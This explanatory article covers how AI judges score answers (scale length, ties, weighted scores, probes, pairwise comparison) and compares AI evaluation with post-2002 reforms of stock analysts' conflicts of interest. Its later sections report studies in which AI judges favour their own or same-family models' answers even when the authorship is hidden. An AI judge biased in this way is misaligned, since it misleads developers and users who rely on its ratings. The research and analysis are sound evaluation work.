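*PersistBench* (2026), a test of when AI assistants should disregard what they remember about a user, chose a five-point scale after a trial on 30 samples. Three judges agreed exactly on 40% of the samples when using a five-point scale and on 13% when using a ten-point scale. But exact agreement is less likely on a longer scale, even if the judges are equally good. Relative to the length of the scale, the judges' scores varied only slightly more with ten points than with five (0.088 compared with 0.073).

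A longer scale does help to pick one winner, because it produces fewer ties. Gondara and colleagues had three AI judges score several answers to each of 4,000 prompts. With an accept-or-reject verdict, the top score was tied in 77% to 78% of prompts. That fell to 60% to 66% on a scale from 1 to 5, and to 40% to 47% on a scale from 0 to 100. For one of the judges, a DeepSeek model, the chosen answer matched the top choice of GPT-4, an older AI model used as the reference, in 51% of prompts with the accept-or-reject verdict, 58% on the 1 to 5 scale and 61% on the 0 to 100 scale. Because the reference was an AI model, these matches don't measure agreement with people.

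The longer scale's advantage was modest because the judges effectively used only two to three times as many levels as on the 1-to-5 scale. Gondara and colleagues then trained small models on the answers selected using each format. No format clearly produced better models than another, but the experiment was too small to rule out modest differences.

Sato and colleagues, who had found that scores bunched more after alignment training, tested three score ranges on four small aligned models. On English grammar corrections, switching from a 0–9 scale to a 1–5 scale raised the correlation with human scores by 0.02 to 0.08 for three models and lowered it slightly for the fourth. On translations into German, the shorter scale reduced bunching for three models, but two models were most accurate on the 0–9 scale. Sato and colleagues still considered changing the score range the most promising remedy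 they tried, provided developers tune it for each model and task.

### Unusual ranges and favourite numbers

A judge can give lower scores on a new range without becoming stricter. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score its own answers to mathematics, science, programming and chatbot questions on thirteen ranges, some deliberately odd. They converted the scores to a common scale from 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot requests, the average was 97.4 with a range of 0 to 5, 93.3 with 0 to 10 and 89.9 with 0.74 to 1.48.

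In further tests with odd ranges, the model tended to give certain numbers. On the 0 to 5 scale, it gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, at 58.5% of cases. A 7.0 is only 80% of the way up that range, so unchanged answers that had received perfect scores lost 20 points after conversion. On a range from 1.3 to 2.04, the model often gave 2.0, which is almost the maximum, so the converted scores changed much less.

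Kim and colleagues made scores on different ranges more comparable by telling the judge to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer. On mathematics problems with the range of 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores more than 10 points away from those on the 0 to 5 scale fell from 65% to 3%. On Arena-Hard it fell only from 97% to 72%, perhaps because "excellent" is harder to define for open-ended answers. The instruction doesn't spread the scores, however. The judge gave 95% of the mathematics answers the maximum.

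Stronger judges were generally less sensitive to the scale's range. Changing the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 shifted 99% of Llama 3.1 8B's scores by more than 10 points, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Qwen3.7-Plus. Writing the judge's instructions in Korean instead of English made GPT-5-mini more sensitive on most tasks, so a scale that works in one language may need retesting in another.

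### New labels, reordered rubrics and examples

When brokers relabelled their scales in 2002, their analysts also re-sorted the stocks. Relabelling an AI judge's scale changes individual scores but barely changes how widely they spread. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept a five-point scale and changed how the prompt presented it. They listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals.

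Each of these changes altered 17% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores on 2,780 answers that people had also rated, and 31% to 46% of the scores from the much smaller Qwen3 8B. The overall distribution stayed similar for every judge except Qwen3 8B. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.57 with the standard prompt and 0.56 to 0.59 with the others. Most of the changes therefore moved individual scores up or down without making them much more or less informative.

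Examples had a larger effect. When Li, Dou and colleagues added an example answer worth 5 to the prompt, 46% of GPT-4o's scores changed, and agreement with people was at or near its best. Example answers worth 1 to 4 were less useful because several judges tended to give other answers the same score as the example.

Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5 thirty scored examples, which cut its average error on the clock drawings from 0.67 points to 0.56. To test whether medical language was making the model cautious, they described the task as a general assessment of image quality. This made the problem worse, reducing the share of top drawings that received a 5 from 22% to 5%.

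### Reading more from the same judge

A probability-weighted score is the average of all possible scores, each weighted by the probability the judge assigns to it. This average can differ between two answers that get the same written score.

Girrbach and colleagues compared weighted scores with ordinary scores from 1 to 10. They measured how often each kind of score favoured the better of two answers, averaged over ten test sets, and broke ties in the ordinary scores at random. They also measured how well each kind correlated with ratings that people or GPT-4 had given to single answers. Of the four models, Selene-1 was trained specifically as a judge, and the other three are general-purpose.

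| Judge | Better answer, ordinary | Better answer, weighted | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.53 | 0.29 |

For three of the judges, weighting improved their choices between two answers but hardly changed their correlation with ratings, as expected if weighting helps mainly by separating ties. For Qwen3 14B, it made both worse. The weighted scores from Selene-1 and Llama still varied little, but they were more accurate than Qwen's, which were much more spread out.

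Weighted scores take almost no extra computation when the model's probabilities are available. When a provider hides them, a developer has to approximate the weighted score by asking for many scores and averaging them. Sato and colleagues used ten scores per item.

Another method skips the written score and uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Girrbach and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates an answer's quality from the activations at the point where the model would write its score. The probe raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy on pairs from 74% to 78%. It also raised accuracy from 66% to 73% on Prometheus, another model trained as a judge, which couldn't follow the prompts for weighted scores at all.

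Probes need examples of good and bad answers to learn from and access to the model's internals, which usually means an open model. Their results varied between training runs, and they matched ratings of single answers less well than ordinary scores did. For Phi-4, the correlation with those ratings fell from 0.59 to about 0.47, possibly because the training pushed the probe's output towards the two extremes.

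The choice of training examples for the probe also mattered. In a test of ranking 22 answers to each prompt, ordinary scores from Qwen3 14B had a rank correlation of 0.40 with a ranking by GPT-5-mini. A probe trained on similar prompts reached 0.46, but one trained on a different collection reached 0.37.

### Comparing answers side by side

Pairwise comparison can also separate tied answers, as it did for GPT-5 in Landesberg's test. The main drawback is the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 22 answers need 231 comparisons, while pointwise scoring needs only 22 scores. The judge's choices can also be circular, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A.

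Showing each pair in both orders doubles the cost again, but it can remove the effect of position. Gondara and colleagues turned each verdict into a number from −2 to +2, with positive numbers favouring the answer in the first position. If q is the judge's real preference for a candidate and b is its preference for the first position, the two orders give

v₁ = q + b and v₂ = −q + b.

b is half the sum of the two verdicts, and q is half their difference. Two of the judges favoured the second position, with an average b of −0.33, while Nvidia's Nemotron favoured the first, with an average of +0.89. When comparing an answer with an identical copy, Nemotron declared a tie only 42% of the time, while the other two did so at least 96% of the time.

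Pairwise results also don't show how good the answers are in absolute terms. In a tournament where every answer is compared with every other, the average win rate is always 50%, so the best answer in a weak group can score as high as the best in a strong one. Rating several answers together on an ordinary scale is a compromise that takes less work and can still produce absolute ratings, as in the test with job applications.

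### When a forced spread adds noise

Imposing a target distribution is justified only if the items really differ by the required amount. If 100 answers all deserve a 5, a judge that gives every answer a 5 makes no errors, though its scores have zero entropy. If the judge must instead give each mark from 1 to 5 to exactly 20 answers, its scores have 2.32 bits of entropy, the maximum for five levels. But those scores contain no information about quality, because quality doesn't vary, and they are wrong by 2 points on average.

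Forcing the target on small groups creates errors even if quality varies across all the items. A judge that ranked every group of five job applications perfectly and gave out each mark once would meet the 20% target exactly. But if the quality levels are random, only about 4% of groups contain one application of each level, and the judge's ratings would be off by 0.59 points on average. GPT-5-mini's average error was 0.53, which suggests that it did not just give out each mark once per group. Larger random groups reduce this error because they resemble the whole population more closely.

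Adjusting the scores afterwards carries a similar risk. Sato and colleagues sampled ten scores per item and gave more weight to scores that people used more often than the model did. The weight of a score was

(its share of human scores) / (its share of the model's scores).

Suppose 8s make up 80% of the model's scores but 20% of people's, while 3s make up 2% of the model's and 10% of people's. Each 8 then has a weight of 0.25 and each 3 a weight of 5. If the model gives an item nine 8s and one 3, the plain average is 7.5, but the weighted average is about 4.6. If the 3 was a random error, the correction has greatly increased its effect on the average.

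The results were mixed, as this reasoning would suggest. On translations into German, the correction reduced bunching for all four models, but the correlation with human scores rose clearly for only one, from 0.35 to 0.38, and fell for another, from 0.20 to 0.15. On grammar corrections, the score correction greatly reduced bunching for one Llama model, but the correlation with human scores fell from 0.18 to almost zero (0.02).

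A target distribution makes more sense when the judge can tell the items apart and the decision depends on rank, such as choosing ten applicants to interview from a large pool. A developer can check whether a forced spread reflects real differences by shuffling the groups and having the judge rate everything again. If many items move from a 1 to a 4, the spread is mostly noise. Stable ratings are a better sign, but they could still reflect a consistent bias, so the developer also needs some human ratings.

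## Did disclosure or the curbs on conflicts of interest change analysts, and who has such conflicts in AI?

Publishing rating distributions was probably not enough to stop analysts from favouring their employers' banking clients. All US brokers that issue ratings have had to publish these distributions since 2002, but the favouritism faded mainly at the firms that regulators also fined and ordered to separate research from investment banking. AI judges earn no fees, but many rate answers from their own model family more highly than other judges do. A developer that grades its own models can benefit from this, knowingly or not, by choosing a judge from the same family.

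### Keeping analysts and bankers apart

The 2002 rules required disclosure and also limited bankers' influence over analysts at every broker. Bankers could no longer supervise analysts or approve their reports. Brokers couldn't pay analysts for particular banking deals or offer a company favourable research to win its business. According to GAO, amendments in 2003 also barred analysts from sales pitches for banking work and prohibited brokers from punishing analysts who criticised a client.

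The Global Settlement went further, but covered only a few firms. Regulators alleged that bankers at these firms had assessed analysts' performance, influenced their pay and implicitly promised potential clients favourable research. In April 2003, ten large firms agreed to reforms and to pay a total of more than $1.4 billion for penalties, compensation for investors, investor education and independent research for the firms' customers. Two more firms settled on much the same terms in 2004.

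The firms had to physically separate their analysts from their bankers, give the research department its own legal staff, and stop linking analysts' pay to banking revenue, even indirectly. Bankers could no longer help decide which companies analysts covered, and the two departments could communicate only in specified circumstances. Each firm also had to hire an independent monitor to check its compliance. Madureira notes that regulators had documented each firm's past violations in detail and could use that record against a firm that offended again.

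Even with these measures, analysts' pay could depend on their firm's total profit, which included banking profit, so a harsh rating that lost a client could reduce the analyst's pay. Analysts and bankers could also talk outside the office. At one firm in the settlement, the system meant to block electronic messages between the two departments failed for almost nine months.

### More sells at the settlement firms

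Before the new rules, the ten settlement firms and other brokers had similar distributions of ratings. Afterwards, the ten were about twice as likely to have an unfavourable average rating on a stock.

Madureira also examined new ratings on their own, leaving out the days when firms switched rating scales. The measure was the odds of an unfavourable rating, meaning the chance that a rating is unfavourable divided by the chance that it isn't. After September 2002, these odds rose about 4.4-fold at other brokers. The settlement firms' odds had been 0.58 times those of other brokers, and became 1.34 times as high. Their own odds therefore rose by a factor of

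4.42 × 1.34 / 0.58 ≈ 10.2.

Disclosure may have contributed to the 4.4-fold rise in the odds at other brokers, along with the plain-meaning requirement, the industry-wide limits on bankers and the falling market. The odds at the settlement firms rose by a further factor of 2.3, which needs another explanation. Part of it may be the sector benchmark that seven of the ten firms adopted.

Later research mostly found that the settlement firms became less optimistic than other brokers. In a study that GAO describes, Guan, Lu and Wong compared ratings of the same stocks from 1998 to 2007. They found that after the reforms, analysts at the settlement firms issued fewer favourable ratings and more unfavourable ones than other analysts. A working paper by Leslie Boni instead found that the settlement firms' ratings became more optimistic after the settlement, but it didn't control for differences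 between analysts or other influences on their ratings, so it is weaker evidence.

### Did analysts stop favouring banking clients?

Comparing how analysts rate their employers' clients with how they rate other companies is a better test of whether conflicts of interest weakened than counting sell ratings. An analyst can issue more sell ratings and still protect the employer's clients.

Madureira did this for the ten settlement firms, counting a company as a client if the firm had been a lead underwriter of the company's shares in the previous two years. A lead underwriter organises a share sale for a fee. Such a tie raised the odds of a favourable rating by 47% before the rules and had no statistically significant effect afterwards.

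Before the rules, investors discounted lead underwriters' ratings for this bias, but not enough. When a broker without an underwriting tie upgraded a stock to buy or started covering it with a buy, the price rose by an average of 2.64% relative to the industry, compared with 1.29% when a lead underwriter did so. Six months later, the stocks rated by brokers without a tie were 3.68% ahead of their industries, while those rated by lead underwriters were not clearly ahead. Madureira found no such difference between the two groups after the rules took effect.

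This evidence covers little more than a year after the rules, so a remaining bias would be easy to miss. In April 2003, the Wall Street Journal used the percentages that brokers now had to publish and found that the top firms still gave their own banking clients higher ratings. Raw percentages can't prove bias, but they gave journalists something to investigate, which was one purpose of disclosure.

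Madureira tested underwriting ties only at the ten settlement firms, so the result can't separate the effect of the settlement from that of the industry-wide rules. In *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) compared other banks with the twelve firms that eventually settled, using data from 1998 to 2009. They counted a company as a client if the bank had helped it sell shares or bonds or advised it on a merger. To allow for differences between companies, they subtracted the median rating of all analysts covering a stock from each analyst's rating. If most analysts rated a client a hold and its own bank rated it a buy, the bank's rating was one level above the median.

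Both groups of banks favoured their clients before the settlement. Afterwards, the bias fell by as much as 81% at the twelve settlement firms and had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at the other banks, whose analysts still gave clients more favourable ratings and fewer unfavourable ones than other analysts did. The researchers found that the move from five rating tiers to three did not explain these results.

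According to Larocque's summary of the study (2017), the bias that remained at the settlement firms soon after the settlement seems to have come from analysts who had worked there before it. New analysts showed no bias and gradually replaced the old ones. At the other banks, both old and new analysts favoured clients. This suggests that the settlement firms changed how they hired or trained analysts, or what their managers expected of them.

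### Which part worked?

Banks outside the settlement had to publish their rating distributions and obey the basic limits on bankers' influence. Their analysts still favoured clients, so those measures together weren't enough, at least at large banks. Corwin and colleagues conclude that the settlement worked by making biased research more costly for the firms it covered.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of separation, because the settlement firms also paid fines, received bad publicity, hired monitors and had to disclose more about how their ratings had performed. Regulators may have watched them more closely too. The comparison also doesn't prove that industry-wide disclosure had no effect, since the bias at other banks might have been worse without it.

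Other studies found that the industry as a whole improved. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, whose study GAO reviewed, found that analysts' tendency to give underwriting clients buy ratings largely disappeared after the reforms, though these analysts were still more reluctant than others to give low ratings. Chen and Chen also found a weaker link between banking business and better ratings. These results may reflect improvement at the settlement firms, which did much of the underwriting and so would strongly influence an industry average. The study by Kadan and colleagues also ended in 2004, while Corwin and colleagues had five more years of data and defined clients more broadly.

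From 2005 to 2010, FINRA took ten actions against brokers over conflicts between research and banking. The five against settlement firms mostly concerned disclosure failures, while three of the five against other firms concerned bankers' influence on analysts' pay. This difference fits the finding that separation was weaker outside the settlement, but ten cases are too few to confirm it. Settlement firms were a small share of the roughly 220 firms that combined research with investment banking at the time, yet they faced half the actions, perhaps because regulators examined them more often.

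### Bad news at the weekend

The rules also seem to have affected the timing of unfavourable ratings. Dong and Hu (2016), in *The impact of NASD Rule 2711 and NYSE Rule 472*, found that analysts became more likely to issue sell ratings and downgrades at weekends, when investors pay less attention. The pattern was stronger among prestigious analysts, whose ratings are more likely to move prices.

Company managers are a valuable source of information and may shut out a critic, so analysts have a reason to keep bad news quiet. A sell rating published at a weekend still counts as a sell in the broker's published distribution, but it may annoy the company less if few investors notice it. Dong and Hu found that prices reacted only partly to these ratings at first and then kept falling. Analysts who tended to publish bad news at weekends also made more accurate forecasts later, as we would expect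 if they had kept their access to managers.

The timing doesn't prove that disclosure caused the shift, since several rules changed together. But a rating distribution doesn't show when ratings were published. Two brokers could each report 15% sells even if one published them on busy trading days and the other on Saturdays.

### The settlement in 2026

The settlement's separation duties no longer apply. A court removed some of them in 2010, mostly those similar to duties in the industry rules. In 2025 the firms asked to end the rest, and the SEC consented on 5 December, according to its release *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, writes in *Time to Move On* that the federal court in New York then approved the change.

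FINRA's Rule 2241 still applies to the former settlement firms and to more than 250 others. It bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and it bars analysts from seeking banking business. Firms must also have barriers that protect analysts from bankers' influence. The most disputed difference between the settlement and the rule is that the settlement required a chaperone for every communication between research and banking staff, whereas Rule 2241 lets each firm decide when a chaperone is appropriate.

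Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, argued in the Wall Street Journal that ending the settlement could make analysts corrupt again. Cook replied that the settlement had not prevented misconduct at the firms it covered. In 2014, FINRA punished several of them, along with firms outside the settlement, because their analysts had helped them seek work on a planned share offering by the retailer Toys "R" Us.

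That case shows that the settlement didn't stop all misconduct, but we can learn little from it about how much the settlement prevented. The persistent bias at other banks up to 2009 somewhat supports Levitt's concern, but those banks were under the older industry rules. Rule 2241, which took effect in 2015, requires firms to identify and manage a wider range of conflicts.

### AI judges that prefer their own answers

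An AI judge has no client or bonus to lose, so a firewall between departments can't change its incentives. The judge can still favour answers from the model it is based on, which researchers call self-preference, or from other models by the same developer.

Measuring self-preference is difficult because a strong model may rate its own answers highly for good reason. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this in much the same way as Corwin and colleagues did with stock ratings, by comparing different judges' opinions of the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. The bias for each answer was

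average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

If the other judges ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias was two places. Across all answers, the bias averaged 1.22 places out of eight, and all eight judges favoured their own answers, even those whose answers ranked among the weakest. It is unlikely that all eight did so because they detected merits that the others missed, though that could explain one judge's higher ratings.

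Hiding which model wrote each answer is the nearest equivalent to a firewall between analyst and banker, but it did not remove self-preference. When the researchers revealed the model's name, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring guide did not eliminate it either. Self-preference was smaller in simulated conversations between doctors and patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

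An AI judge may favour an answer partly because it contains the judge's own mistakes. If a model has learned the false claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it may write this in an answer and later mark the answer as accurate. Instructing it to be impartial wouldn't help, because it can't detect the error. Ansari and colleagues compared AI judges only with one another, so their results can't show how much of the bias came from shared mistakes and how much from style.

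### Preference for the same family

A developer might not let a model grade itself but still use another of its own models as the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this arrangement with four older families of open models. The judges compared pairs of answers from different families, and no judge saw its own answers. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win.

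| Family | Its own family's judge | Other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The Llama difference was calculated from unrounded figures.) The table also shows why looking at only one judge is misleading. Qwen's judge looked strongly biased because it gave its own family's answers a much higher win rate than the others, while Yi's judge looked fair because it gave its own family about the same win rate as the others. But the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst. When the researchers compared different judges on the same family's answers, they found that Qwen's and Yi's judges were equally biased.

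The same problem arises with stock analysts, since a broker's clients may really be better companies. Comparing the broker's ratings with other brokers' ratings of the same companies helps to tell bias from quality.

Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. On average, a judge assigned each token (a word or part of a word) about twice as much probability when the answer came from its own family. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect of sharing a family by 61%. The judges may prefer text similar to what they would have written, although the adjustment doesn't prove that this similarity caused the preference. Adjusting for human opinions of the answers did not reduce the effect, but the people often disagreed, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

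Other studies found smaller effects or none. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family. The comparison adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges raised their own families' win rates by 3.8 and 2.6 points compared with other judges, while a Qwen judge lowered its family's by 2.8.

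*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference for answers from Llama, Qwen and Sarvam models. It used human scores to adjust for differences in quality, and the remaining effects were all below 0.04 standard deviations. Same-family preference is therefore common but not universal, and a family can show it in one test but not another.

Using a more capable judge may not reduce its bias toward its own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, as described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). The study used pairs of answers of equal quality, so a consistent preference for the judge's own answer would indicate bias. More capable models were no less biased, and in some cases were more biased. Having judges score several aspects of an answer separately cut the bias by about 31.5% on average.

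### The developer has the conflict

The firm that chooses the judge may gain from a high score, even though the judge doesn't. A developer can use good results to attract customers and investors, and it often decides which judge to use, how to prompt it and which results to publish. Its conflict of interest resembles that of a broker that earned fees from the companies it rated.

The size of the family effect matters because competing models often score almost the same. Awuni and colleagues found an average lift of 6.7 points across the four families, while the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of chatbots, was 1.09 points. The two tests used different models and methods, so the lift might be smaller on that ranking, but even a fraction of it could change the order.

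A panel with judges from several families reduces the advantage. If one of four judges comes from the developer's family and raises the developer's win rate by 6.7 points, the panel's average rises by about 1.7 points. A competitor gets a similar boost only if its own family has a judge on the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel that represented the families equally. Ansari and colleagues also recommend panels from different families for medical tests, where OpenAI's models are the most popular judges, according to a review they cite.

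Developers often train models on text written by other developers' models, and a judge may favour a model trained on text from the judge's own model family. As Tech Times notes, most developers don't disclose the sources of their training data, so a judge that looks independent may not be. Investors before 2002 faced a similar problem when a broker wrote only that it "may own" options in a company.

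A developer that reports an absolute score, such as the share of its model's answers that pass a test, can also raise it by choosing a lenient judge from any family, not just its own. Judges differed widely in Sunkavalli's essay study, so this choice can matter a great deal. Using one judge for all the competing models mostly removes the effect of uniform leniency, but not that of a judge's preference for its own family.

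The studies of self-preference show that a developer could raise its model's scores by its choice of judge, but they don't show that developers choose judges for this reason. A developer may use its own model as the judge because it is cheap, familiar or able to handle confidential data, and the scores would benefit just as much as if the developer had intended it. Keeping the people who sell the model from choosing the judge could reduce deliberate manipulation, but only a different judge or a correction to the scores would address the judge's own bias.

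### What developers must report

Two important AI laws require developers to report on their evaluations, but neither explicitly requires them to describe automated graders or publish score distributions. The EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to document their evaluation methods, criteria, metrics and results in detail. A detailed account of a method should arguably identify any AI judge used, but the Act doesn't list this separately. Developers must give the documentation to regulators on request, so people who read a published score may never see it.

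California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier AI models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Readers can learn something from this about who did the grading, much as investors can learn from brokers' client percentages who might have a conflict. But a developer could meet that requirement without revealing which model served as the judge or how often it gave each score.
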